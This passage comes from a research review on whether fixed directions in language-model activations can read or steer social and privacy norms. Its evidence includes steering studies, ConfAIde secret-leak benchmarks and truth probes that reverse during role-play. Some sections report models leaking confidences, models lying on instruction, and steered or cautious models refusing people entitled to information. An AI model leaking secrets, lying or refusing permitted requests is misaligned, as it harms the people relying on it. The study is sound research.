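| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, so the vectors had a strong effect on the letter even when they had no effect on the judgement or pushed it the wrong way. This happened because Gao and colleagues took the activations just before the answer, when the model is about to write a letter. The difference of means therefore includes the difference between being about to write C and being about to write A. Taking the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, removed 98 per cent of the effect on the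 letter but also left almost no effect on the judgement.

The problem is not universal. In a larger test that also varied the labels and the order of the options, Qwen's answers followed the meaning more than the letter. The four models' answers on Social Chemistry 101, where the labels were "bad", "ok" and "good", did the same on average. Averaging vectors extracted under all six assignments of letters also helped, and three of the four models' answers then followed the meaning more.

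Gao and colleagues cite the value study by Dang and colleagues as an example of this kind of steering, but the letter explanation fits it poorly. Dang and colleagues extracted their vectors from the text of the options and randomized the letters in the test. They also steered at layers between about 30 and 53 per cent of the way through their models. Gao and colleagues, who used different models, found that the letter outweighed the meaning only later, by 62.5 per cent of the way through.

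A more serious worry is that choices between options may not predict what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. A vector for refusal made the models much more likely to choose refusing options but did not make them refuse more in free text. A vector for sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, made free text more sycophantic without increasing sycophantic choices. The value study measured only choices between A and B, so it does not show that a model steered towards secular values would give more secular advice. The evidence that steering changes free text is better for country vectors, because the steered models wrote different recipes and stories.

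### Values and facts are not norms of conduct

A norm of conduct concerns what other people will accept, which can differ from what someone values or would do. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how far people would follow their own preferences with how socially appropriate they considered this. In Brazil and India, people were more permissive about their own choices than about what is appropriate, while the reverse was true in the United States and South Africa. A vector fitted to personal choices would therefore overstate how permissive the norm is in Brazil and India and understate it in the United States and South Africa.

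Knowing facts about a culture is also not enough to know how to behave in it. A model may know which country a rule about removing shoes comes from but not whether a plumber on an urgent call has to follow it. Likewise, a Turkish vector that produces Turkish names and dishes could still leave the model too casual with a Turkish professor.

NormBank is closer to conduct because its labels depend on who is acting and where. Gao and colleagues used pairs like the chef and the engineer to test whether steering helps a model tell such contexts apart. They added the same vector in both contexts and checked how often the model rated the right one higher. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points lower than with random vectors, depending on how the model had to answer. Vectors averaged over all six letter assignments did not help either. A vector that raises the acceptability rating for cooking on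 a boat raises it for the engineer as well as the chef.

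## Privacy norms and their several parameters

A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a consulting specialist to plan the treatment, but not with friends at a dinner party. The information, the speaker and the patient are the same in both cases. Privacy is a good test of fixed directions because an established theory lists the parts of the context that matter, so researchers can vary them one at a time.

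### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is any transfer of information from one party to another. It respects privacy if it follows the norms of its part of social life, such as health care or education. Those norms have five parameters.

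| Parameter | Consultation | Dinner party |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The doctor | The doctor |
| Recipient | A specialist | Friends |
| Information type | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | As casual conversation |

The transmission principle covers the terms on which information passes, for example with the subject's consent, because the law requires it, or in exchange for money. It is the least familiar of the five parameters, but a change in it alone can matter. People in a street can see one another, but when someone installs a video camera there, the people it films cannot see who is watching them, so the flow of information is no longer reciprocal.

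Nissenbaum argues that a description is ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth, the use of the information, and she is increasingly persuaded. She also holds that people can criticize norms by asking whether they serve the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality, for example, serves health care because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can justify telling public health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes.

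### Matching the recipient to the information

On this theory, no type of information is private in itself, and no recipient is entitled to everything. A specialist may receive a diagnosis and an accountant may receive a tax number, but not the other way round. This is the same matching pattern as with blunt and deferential requests. A weighted sum of recipient and information type therefore cannot separate proper flows from improper ones unless an earlier layer has related recipient to type.

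Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, describe the norm with two facts that already account for how its parameters relate: whether the current activity requires the information, and whether the recipient is entitled to it for that purpose. Sharing is right only if both hold. If each fact counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when sharing is right, so a fixed direction could read the norm from these two facts. The hard part is working out who is entitled. A courier may need a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but is not entitled to it when the two are comparing laptops on a forum.

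Ebead and colleagues had pairs of language models play such scenes, with one model trying to obtain private information from the other. In the basic set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave the information away when neither condition held and always did when both held. It made more mistakes when a real process needed the information but the wrong person asked. In one scene, a student who was due a refund gave his bank details to a fellow student, even though the billing office, not the other student, needed them. The other three models tested also disclosed information to the wrong person in such scenes.

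### Probing four models for the norm

A 2026 study looked for contextual integrity inside Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers wrote 500 matched pairs of short descriptions covering ten types of information. One pair described the doctor at the consultation and at the dinner party. Each prompt asked the model to evaluate the practice and ended with the unfinished sentence "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is".

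They trained linear probes to separate the appropriate descriptions from the inappropriate ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random appropriate description above a random inappropriate one. Guessing scores 0.5. In all four models, the probe at the best layer scored 1, the maximum.

The matched pairs make a perfect score easier than it sounds. Only one description in the doctor's pair contains "treatment plan", and only the other contains "dinner party" and "casual". A probe could do well by detecting professional settings. Scenarios from an outside benchmark are a harder test, and the results there varied with the method:

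| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.43 |
| First three principal components | 0.77 |
| Linear probe trained on the matched pairs | Up to 0.84 |

The researchers conclude that contextual privacy is a subspace with several dimensions, not a single direction. The failure of the first principal component does not rule out a single direction, however. That component also failed in the earlier example with four invented sentences, where another direction separated the sentences perfectly.

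The best score in the table came from a single direction, because a linear probe has only one weight vector. Even a linear classifier that uses three principal components ends up with one direction, because

a₁(v₁ · h) + a₂(v₂ · h) + a₃(v₃ · h) = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃) · h

The rise from 0.43 to 0.77 may only mean that the right direction is a mixture of the three components, so it doesn't show that reading the norm takes three directions.

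An AUROC of 0.84 does not fully support the reading claim, which requires the same cut-off everywhere as well as the same vector. If two appropriate flows score 2 and 3 and two inappropriate ones score 4 and 5, the AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 1 carried over from the training data would label all four inappropriate. Still, a vector learned from one set of scenarios ranked a different set fairly well, which is good evidence that much of the norm can be read from one direction.

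### A test for separate parameters

The same researchers then asked whether the models represent information type, recipient and transmission principle separately. For each parameter, they wrote 100 base contexts and filled in five different values, which gave 500 examples. In one context, somebody asks a coworker about Jordan's chronic illness, which Jordan has given permission to share. In the five versions, the person asking is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist.

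For each of the three parameters, they found the four-dimensional subspace that best distinguished its five values. They then projected each parameter's examples into all three subspaces and trained a classifier to identify the parameter's value. Each subspace gave nearly perfect accuracy for its own parameter, but only 19 to 27 per cent for the other two, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

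This is weak evidence of clean separation because the researchers fitted each subspace to all 500 examples, labels included, before they cross-validated the classifier. Activations have thousands of entries, and when there are more entries than examples, a method of this kind can separate even arbitrary labels on the data used to fit it, unless something limits overfitting. A subspace fitted to arbitrary labels could also score near chance on the other parameters.

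In a second test, the researchers found that the first principal components for the three parameters were less similar to one another than those of three random groups drawn from all 1,500 examples. Random groups contain the same mixture of variation, so their components should nearly coincide. The test therefore shows that the three parameters have different directions, but not that the directions are close to perpendicular.

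We should expect a model to distinguish a journalist from an employer, since the words are in the prompt. A model can also have separate directions for the parameters and a single direction for the verdict, as in the earlier example with the coordinates (a, f, af).

### Recognizing a secret and keeping it

The probing study also tested the models' behaviour in role-plays. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has told Cameron in confidence about an eating disorder. At lunch, another colleague asks why Alex has been away so much. Llama-3.1-8B revealed the private information in 42.5 per cent of 200 such role-plays, although a probe could classify the written descriptions perfectly.

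The researchers attribute the leaks to a gap between what a model represents and what it does. They may be right, but the probe and the role-plays used different texts. A model may work out whether a practice is acceptable when it is asked to evaluate the practice, but not while it is playing Cameron.

Comparing models' judgements and behaviour in the same scenarios gives more convincing evidence. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark called ConfAIde. Its third tier has 270 stories in which one person could reveal another's secret, often for a good reason such as comforting somebody with the same illness. Asked directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer in 4 per cent of the stories and GPT-4 in 6 per cent. When writing the character's reply, ChatGPT revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 93 per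 cent of the stories, and GPT-4 in 22 per cent.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also read ChatGPT's written reasoning in cases where it leaked a secret. In about half of these cases, ChatGPT said in its reasoning that privacy mattered but revealed the secret anyway. In another 38 per cent, it lost track of who knew what and assumed that the listener already knew the secret. Newer models have long since replaced ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the rates are out of date. *Privacy in Action* (2025) treats such leaks as part of a wider pattern in which models choose the right answer from a list more reliably than they produce it in free text.

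Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, asked four vision-language models where photographs were taken. People had labelled each photograph with the right level of detail: nothing as specific as a country (for a private home, for example), the country or city, or the exact place (for a famous landmark). The models' replies matched the right level in only 28 to 47 per cent of cases, while linear probes on the last token of the same prompts identified it in 54 to 59 per cent.

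Some of the probes' advantage comes from their training on hundreds of labelled photographs, which fitted them to the annotators' standard. The models answered without those labels. When Chen and colleagues asked the models directly which level was permissible, three of them were right about 40 per cent of the time, no better than always choosing the most common level. Qwen3.5-4B was right 58 per cent of the time, about as often as its probe.

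### Adding one vector or three

To reduce the leaks, the probing study turned each parameter's first principal component into a steering vector of length 1. The researchers added all three at the same strength to activations at five layers:

h' = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_terms)

They compared this with adding one vector at a time and with adding the linear probe's direction. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that leaked.

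| Vector added | Role-plays (α = 1) | ConfAIde stories (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 24.1 |
| Linear probe's direction | 21.5 | 47.4 |
| Information type | 23.0 | 58.5 |
| Recipient | 18.5 | 62.6 |
| Transmission principle | 27.5 | 53.3 |
| All three parameters | 0.5 | 2.6 |

The study's main table gives 5.0 per cent for the combined vectors in the role-plays, but the correct figure is 0.5 per cent. The table lists a reduction of 98.8 per cent beside it, which matches 0.5 (1 − 0.5/42.5 = 0.988), whereas 5.0 would give a reduction of 88.2 per cent (1 − 5.0/42.5 = 0.882). The appendices also give 0.5 per cent.

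On the ConfAIde stories, each vector alone more than doubled the leaks, while the three together nearly eliminated them. The researchers infer that a single direction cannot control contextual privacy. But the method adds αu to the activation in every scenario, where u = v_type + v_recipient + v_terms, so at each layer it uses one fixed vector. The experiment therefore shows that one fixed vector, u, worked far better than any of its three components. It would test several directions if their relative strengths changed with the context, for instance if the recipient vector were given more weight when a stranger was asking.

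The sum, u, is also longer than the individual vectors. If the three are perpendicular, u has length √3, or about 1.73, so at α = 0.5 the combined push has length 0.87. The probe's direction at α = 1 gives a push of similar length, 1, but leakage on ConfAIde was then 21.9 per cent, far above the 2.6 per cent with the combined push. The choice of direction therefore matters as well as the length.

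The probe's direction was a poor baseline. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for steering. The probe was also trained to judge descriptions of other people's conduct, which is a different task from keeping a secret. The researchers reversed its direction so that adding it moved activations towards "inappropriate", presumably because a model that judges a disclosure improper will withhold it. Even if that works perfectly, the vector would also make the doctor's conversation with the specialist seem improper. A stronger single-vector baseline would come from comparing cases where a model leaked private information with cases where it did not. *SALT* (2025) builds a vector this way to keep private details out of a model's written reasoning.

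The meaning of the three parameter vectors is also unclear. The first principal component for recipients captures the largest difference among specialists, relatives, employers, strangers and journalists, but that difference may not be how much they are entitled to know. Its sign is arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same variation.

A follow-up experiment suggests that this is a real problem. The researchers generated new examples for all five parameters and extracted the vectors again. When added alone, the new vector for information type raised leakage in the role-plays from 42.5 to 50.0 per cent, whereas the old one had reduced it to 23.0. The new recipient vector raised leakage to 53.0 per cent, compared with 18.5 for the old one. The researchers blame noise from the two extra parameters, but those cannot affect a vector added alone. The new examples must have produced quite different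 vectors, perhaps with the opposite signs.

Results for the other models were mixed. At α = 1, the combined vectors cut leakage on ConfAIde from 25.9 to 1.9 per cent in Mistral and from 38.5 to 15.2 per cent in Qwen, but raised it from 23.7 to 43.3 per cent in Llama-2.

### Replies that reveal nothing

The three vectors separately raised the log-odds of a leak on the ConfAIde stories by about 1.49, 1.66 and 1.28, but adding them together reduced leakage from 24 to 2.6 per cent. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds to the log-odds of a behaviour. If the three effects added up, leakage would have risen to 96 per cent.

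The three vectors together may have steered the model so strongly that its replies broke down. The researchers gave the steered Llama-3.1-8B 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| Vector added | α | Helpfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.58 | 4.76 | 4.89 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
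| Linear probe's direction | 1 | 1.07 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| All three parameters | 0.5 | 1.04 | 2.53 | 1.51 |
| All three parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the steering strength that reduced leakage to 2.6 per cent, the model was almost useless for other tasks. At α = 1, it leaked no ConfAIde secrets, but its replies got the lowest possible rating on every scale. The researchers call the decline manageable and recommend weaker steering, but the 2.6 per cent result they cite comes from the setting with a helpfulness of 1.04.

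A breakdown in the model's replies cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe's direction at α = 1 damaged ordinary replies about as badly, yet raised leakage on a second benchmark from 18.0 to 64.7 per cent.

The researchers also report a compliance rate, which is supposed to fall when a model refuses to share something it should share or writes nonsense. In the role-plays at α = 1, the combined vectors scored 90 per cent. Either the model replied much better in role-plays than to ordinary instructions, or the grader, also GPT-4o-mini, was lenient. The grader's instructions stated that the assistant should not reveal the private information, which gave it little basis for marking down an unhelpful reply.

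The unsteered results support the same conclusion. In the role-plays, 42.5 per cent of replies leaked and 57.5 per cent complied. These add up to 100 per cent, so every reply that kept the secret must have counted as compliant. On ConfAIde, 70.4 per cent of replies were refusals and 75.6 per cent complied, so at least 46 per cent (70.4 + 75.6 − 100) were refusals that counted as compliant.

Mireshghallah and colleagues asked five people about each of the 270 stories, and a majority preferred to disclose the secret in only 9. A model that never revealed anything would agree with the majority 97 per cent of the time.

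The second benchmark, *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), contains 6,351 cases from court records, company policies and an official compliance checker. It could have provided a better test because many of the cases describe lawful practices. For example, the cases on American medical privacy law include 86 permitted disclosures and only 19 prohibited ones. But the steering study used the benchmark to test prohibited practices. Neither outside test shows whether the steered model would still give the diagnosis to the specialist.

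### Tests in which some information must be shared

ConfAIde's fourth tier shows that measuring leakage alone can be misleading, because a model can avoid leaking a secret by also leaving out information people need. The model summarizes a meeting where colleagues discussed a secret about someone who joined later, such as a surprise party, and an announcement that everyone needs to know. The summary goes to all of them, so it must include the announcement and omit the secret.

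| Model | Revealed the secret | Omitted the announcement | Made either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 21% | 77% | 87% |

Llama 2 leaked less private information than GPT-4, but it also usually left out the announcement. The tier has only 20 meeting transcripts, but the gap between the two models' total errors is large.

Newer benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also test whether agents share what they must and withhold what they must not share. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests fifteen agents on both. One task is to tell a colleague when the user is already booked. *CI-Work* (2026) includes four essential and four sensitive pieces of information in each workplace scenario. Models that conveyed more of the essential information also tended to leak more of the sensitive information, with a correlation of 0.40. One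 would expect this if models differ partly in their general willingness to share, which a fixed vector could change, and not only in how well they distinguish essential from sensitive information.

Making a model more cautious in general can also make it refuse legitimate requests. When Ebead and colleagues gave a character memories of being sceptical, it was more reluctant to share and sometimes refused people who were entitled to the information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play the scenes at all, including one in which a university employee needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend.

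Chen and colleagues measured how often a model revealed too much or too little about a photograph's location when steered with a fixed vector. To compute the vector, they took the average activation for replies that revealed the least and subtracted the average for the more revealing replies. They added the same vector for every photograph, whether of a private home or a landmark. The table gives the percentage of replies with each kind of error.

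| Model | Too much: unsteered | Too much: steered | Too little: unsteered | Too little: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0 | 19.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6 | 34.7 | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 40.7 | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 | 19.2 | 40.8 | 42.7 |

In every model, the vector reduced excessive detail but increased excessive vagueness, and overall accuracy rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points. In Llama, the share of replies that revealed too much fell by 16 points, but the share that revealed too little rose by about 10 points, offsetting almost two thirds of the improvement.

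## Representations that change during a conversation

In the privacy tests, the facts of each case stayed the same while the model replied, but people in conversation can change such facts themselves. Two colleagues might call each other "Dr Khan" and "Dr Lind" until Dr Khan says, "Please, call me Amina." From then on, "Good morning, Dr Khan" sounds cold, although it was the right greeting before.

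### Politeness as negotiation

The linguists Gino Eelen (2001) and Richard Watts (2003) put changes of this kind at the centre of politeness research. They wanted researchers to study how people judge one another's behaviour as they interact, instead of using a theory to predict which behaviour is polite. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, conclude that no utterance is polite in itself. "Oi! Pen!" looks rude on paper, but friends who enjoy banter may find it appropriate.

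Much of Locher and Watts's evidence comes from recordings of families. In one, a woman challenges her husband's plans for earning money after he retires, with long silences and almost no softening. Brown and Levinson's theory predicts softening, but Locher and Watts think this family treats such challenges as normal in an argument, neither polite nor rude. In another recording, dinner guests praise the food. Locher and Watts consider this merely appropriate, because guests are expected to do so. When one guest tells the hosts' daughter that she gets more beautiful every time, the compliment goes beyond what the occasion requires, so people may notice it as polite.

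If people negotiate politeness in this way, no one can list in advance what is appropriate in each context. Brown and Levinson's formula would need new scores whenever a remark changed the relationship between the speakers.

One reply is that negotiation presupposes shared expectations. "Call me Amina" works only if both colleagues know what first names signal. Locher and Watts accept much of this. They explain people's judgements by frames, or expectations based on past experience, and say that an analyst must know what is appropriate in an interaction before identifying what stands out. Haugh (2007), in *The discursive challenge to politeness research*, criticizes their approach and argues that researchers should look for the norms that participants invoke, in explicit comments or in how they respond to each other. At the dinner party, the host asks "may I interrupt?" before offering coffee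 in the middle of a guest's story, and the guest says yes. Both seem to know that a host may interrupt for this purpose and that she should ask first.

An agreement to use first names becomes part of the text a language model processes before the next greeting. If the model's layers incorporate the agreement into later activations, projections onto a fixed direction could change to reflect it. The best evidence on whether projections change in this way concerns facts and ethics rather than manners.

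### Measuring factuality during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B using two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Relevant questions concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" after a discussion of consciousness (qualia are subjective experiences).

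They added each question to the end of a conversation, supplied "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the activation at that word. Supplying both answers let them compare how the model represents true and false answers, regardless of which it would have given. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was true, using 90 per cent of the generic questions, asked with no earlier conversation. The probe's weights w form the "factuality" direction. They derived an "ethics" direction in the same way from questions about right and wrong.

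The probe gives answer a to question q the score φ(q, a) = w · h + b. If a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one, the margin is the sum over all questions of

φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

Suppose for the question about sound, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores were swapped, it would add −5. The constant b cancels, so the margin equals w · Σ(h⁺ − h⁻). The margin becomes negative when the summed difference between the representations of true and false answers points more than 90 degrees away from w.

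Like AUROC, the margin doesn't change when both answers shift equally. Lampinen and colleagues saw some shift of this kind in the conversation about consciousness, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee that the same cut-off works throughout.

### Opposite day and role play

In the simplest test, the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including a reply that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The factuality margin on held-out generic questions shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. The ethics margin also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern for both margins.

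The direction might have represented the reply that fits the situation, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second factuality direction on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as true. They used this more robust direction to study two role-play conversations. One was a published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the other, a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

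In both conversations, the margin reversed for relevant questions and stayed roughly the same for generic ones. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as though it had. The results were similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. Gemma's answers also changed, as the table of its accuracy shows.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
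|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

Other tests varied the model's role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model spoke for each side in turn. In another test, the researchers extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the true answers but did not fully recover. The margin for generic questions fell, which the researchers had not expected.

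Stories had much less effect than role plays. The margins hardly moved after the model told a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one tested. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed in the same way as the largest one, though less strongly. The 4-billion-parameter version changed little, possibly because it processes long conversations less well.

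The effect of steering could also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma with another direction, taken from the token before the answer, where it predicted whether "Yes" was correct. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma answer "Yes" more often to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma answer "No" more often. The effect on the consciousness questions stayed much the same. Because this direction comes from a different token, the result does not show that the factuality direction itself influences Gemma's answers.

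### Two readings of a reversed projection

The factuality direction matched truth in short prompts but stopped matching it in long conversations, so a researcher can't tell from a high projection whether an answer is true. On one reading, the direction stopped representing factuality. Fixed directions would then fail as measures of factuality, and they might fail in the same way for norms.

On the other interpretation, the direction always tracked the answer that fits the model's current role. That is the true answer for a chatbot in its usual role, but a different answer for a chatbot playing a god. The direction would then have a fixed meaning, and only the answer it tracks would depend on context, as the reading claim about norms requires.

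Most of the controls favour the role reading. A direction that had lost its meaning would probably give margins near zero, but the margins were clearly negative. They also changed with the role during the argument. The results on generic questions fit too, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. After telling a story, the model answers as itself again, so its projections should change little.

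The robust direction is harder to explain. The researchers trained it to score true answers higher even on opposite day, when the role calls for false ones, so it can't simply track what the current character would say. It might track what the character believes. Someone playing opposite day knows the truth but says the opposite, while the self-declared god believes what it says. This explanation fits all the results, but it was made to fit them, so it needs a new test.

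The robust direction could also have failed because its training included only one kind of reversal, so it may work only for that prompt. The table illustrates this possibility with invented numbers. It gives the average difference between the activations for true and false answers in each of three contexts, and the dot product of that difference with three fixed vectors.

| Context | True minus false | With (1, 0) | With (0, 1) | With (−0.6, 1) |
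|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Opposite day | (−4, 3) | −4 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Role play | (−4, −2) | −4 | −2 | 0.4 |

The vector (1, 0) reverses on opposite day. The vector (0, 1), like the robust direction, does not reverse on opposite day but does in the role play. Yet (−0.6, 1) gives true answers a higher average score than false ones in all three contexts. No vector could do this if the average difference between true and false answers in one context were exactly the opposite of that in another. If no two contexts have exactly opposite differences, a reversal along one direction may only show that the researcher chose the wrong direction.

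*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a fixed direction in Llama 3.3 70B whose content depends on context. Probes trained on ordinary truths, such as definitions and facts about fiction, did little better than chance on statements that followed a request to pretend to be dishonest. In that data set, true statements counted as lies because the user had asked for false ones. But a single probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one, so it ranked true statements higher in ordinary contexts and false ones higher after the request for dishonesty.

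Lampinen and colleagues had instead trained their robust direction to keep ranking true answers higher on opposite day. Large models thus seem to contain both kinds of direction, and the training labels determine which one a researcher finds. Ying and colleagues tested their probe on new examples of the same kinds as its training data, so their result doesn't show that the probe would work in unfamiliar kinds of conversation.

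### Belief, role and repetition

If truth directions generally tracked a character's beliefs, they should reverse whenever a model plays someone with outdated views. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 historical characters. It compared falsehoods that a character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, with falsehoods the character would have rejected.

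A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The truth probe still scored the character's false beliefs only slightly higher than other falsehoods. Further training on answers in character raised the scores of these beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average falsehood scores 0 and the average truth 1. When challenged, the trained model maintained these beliefs just 14 per cent of the time.

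These results count against the role reading, at least for this probe. The statements were in the user's message, where they might count as the user's claims, but placing them in the model's own reply gave similar results. The direction may respond more to what the model has already said. In the chakra conversation, the model had apparently already made claims on the topic of the questions, whereas the historical characters came from a description or from examples of how they talk.

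*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) offers some support for this idea. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and applied it unchanged in later turns. On questions held out from training, when the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on average. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise, but the effect did not replicate on four other models. The Qwen probe's estimate still depended partly on whether the answer was true, since it rose when the user persuaded the model to adopt a correct answer and fell when the user talked the model out of one.

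Irrelevant text can also change a projection. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes usually responded sensibly to an earlier sentence. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should make "The children are wet" more likely. But unrelated sentences often changed the scores too. A useful control for the role plays would be to ask the chakra questions after an equally long conversation about gardening.

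### Directions that rotate between layers

The reversals described so far happened over several turns of a conversation. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found one that happens between layers while the model processes a single prompt. They told Llama-3.1-8B either to be honest or to lie, then asked it about true and false statements. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, separately for each instruction.

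The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers. They began to separate around layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up almost opposite. The model seems to retrieve the fact first and then transform it into the answer the instruction requires. The same thing happened when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was on another person's left or right.

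A reversed projection in a late layer therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the fact, since an earlier layer may still represent it in the usual way. But Lampinen and colleagues found reversed projections at almost every layer where they could read factuality reliably. So playing a sincere character may differ from lying on instruction, although the two experiments used different models and probes.

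Yang and colleagues also replaced the output of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, with the heads' average output from runs in which the model lied. This produced both the rotation and the false answers, which suggests a common cause but does not show that the rotation itself makes the model lie. They leave open whether social perspective-taking, such as working out how a remark will seem to its hearer, involves a similar rotation.

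Sparse autoencoders don't account for such changes. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that they rest on two assumptions: that the features active at different tokens are independent, and that about the same number are needed throughout a text. The second can fail if a conversation accumulates relevant facts. The paper proposes splitting each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. An agreement to use first names would be in the new part when someone makes it, and presumably in the predictable part afterwards.

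A projection can also drift while the direction keeps a clear meaning. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for hundreds of characters from the average for a model's normal behaviour. Steering away from the normal end made models more likely to take on other characters, which suggests that the direction has some influence on the role a model plays. Projections stayed near the normal end during conversations about programming, but drifted away when users were in distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. The consciousness role play is the kind of conversation in which projections drifted, so researchers could check whether the factuality margin reverses when the model drifts out of its normal role.

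### Separating truth, belief and speech

Liars with false beliefs could help to decide between the two interpretations of the direction. A liar who thinks the Earth is flat will say that it is round, which is true but not what the liar believes. The table shows how the answer "The Earth is round" should score under each interpretation.

| Character | Truth | Character's belief | Character's speech |
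|---|---|---|---|
| Honest astronomer | High | High | High |
| Lying astronomer | High | High | Low |
| Honest flat-earther | High | Low | Low |
| Lying flat-earther | High | Low | High |

Opposite day resembles the lying astronomer, and the chakra conversation resembles the honest flat-earther. The robust direction matched the belief column in both, but only the chakra result was a real test, because the direction's training included the opposite-day labels. To test whether the direction has a stable meaning, researchers would have to choose it in advance and try it on many new characters. Its meaning would be stable if its scores kept matching the same column, but the lost-meaning reading would be right if the matching column changed from one character to the next.

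The evidence comes from only a few conversations, most of them tested on Gemma alone. Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality after the answer, so they could not easily test whether it had influenced the answer. They also note that asking a question might itself change the model's role. None of the experiments measured politeness.

A reversal could be the right result for politeness, because a conversation can change which greeting is appropriate, though it can't change the shape of the Earth. If Dr Khan asks to be called Amina, a direction for appropriateness should rank "Good morning, Dr Khan" above "Morning, Amina" before her request and below it afterwards. Greetings for a third colleague, who has made no such request, should keep their order, like the generic questions. Greetings for Dr Khan should also keep their order if the conversation instead contains a story in which two other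 people drop their titles.

*BayesBench* (2026) has a suitable procedure for tracking such a change. It reveals the facts of a social conflict one at a time. After each fact, it asks the model whether the narrator was in the wrong, then removes the question from the conversation. *BayesBench* records only the model's answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also defines a change of belief by what a model says and does. Recording activations at each step would show whether the projection changes when Amina makes her request or only after several casual exchanges. A gradual build-up could produce a fairly sudden change in behaviour, because the S-shaped curve in the formula by Bigelow and colleagues is steep in the middle.

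The test would also need a rude character. Insulting Amina may suit such a character, but the insult is still inappropriate unless she accepts it as a joke. This distinction matters because the ethics direction reversed on opposite day, when the instruction changed which answers the model was supposed to give but not what was right.

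## Steering that depends on the context

One fixed vector made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras before a long conversation, and less likely to do so afterwards. A vector's effect can also reverse from one short question to the next. Most of the reversals researchers have measured are failures, but a vector that made replies more formal with a manager and more casual with a sister would be following a norm of speech.

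### How evenly one vector works

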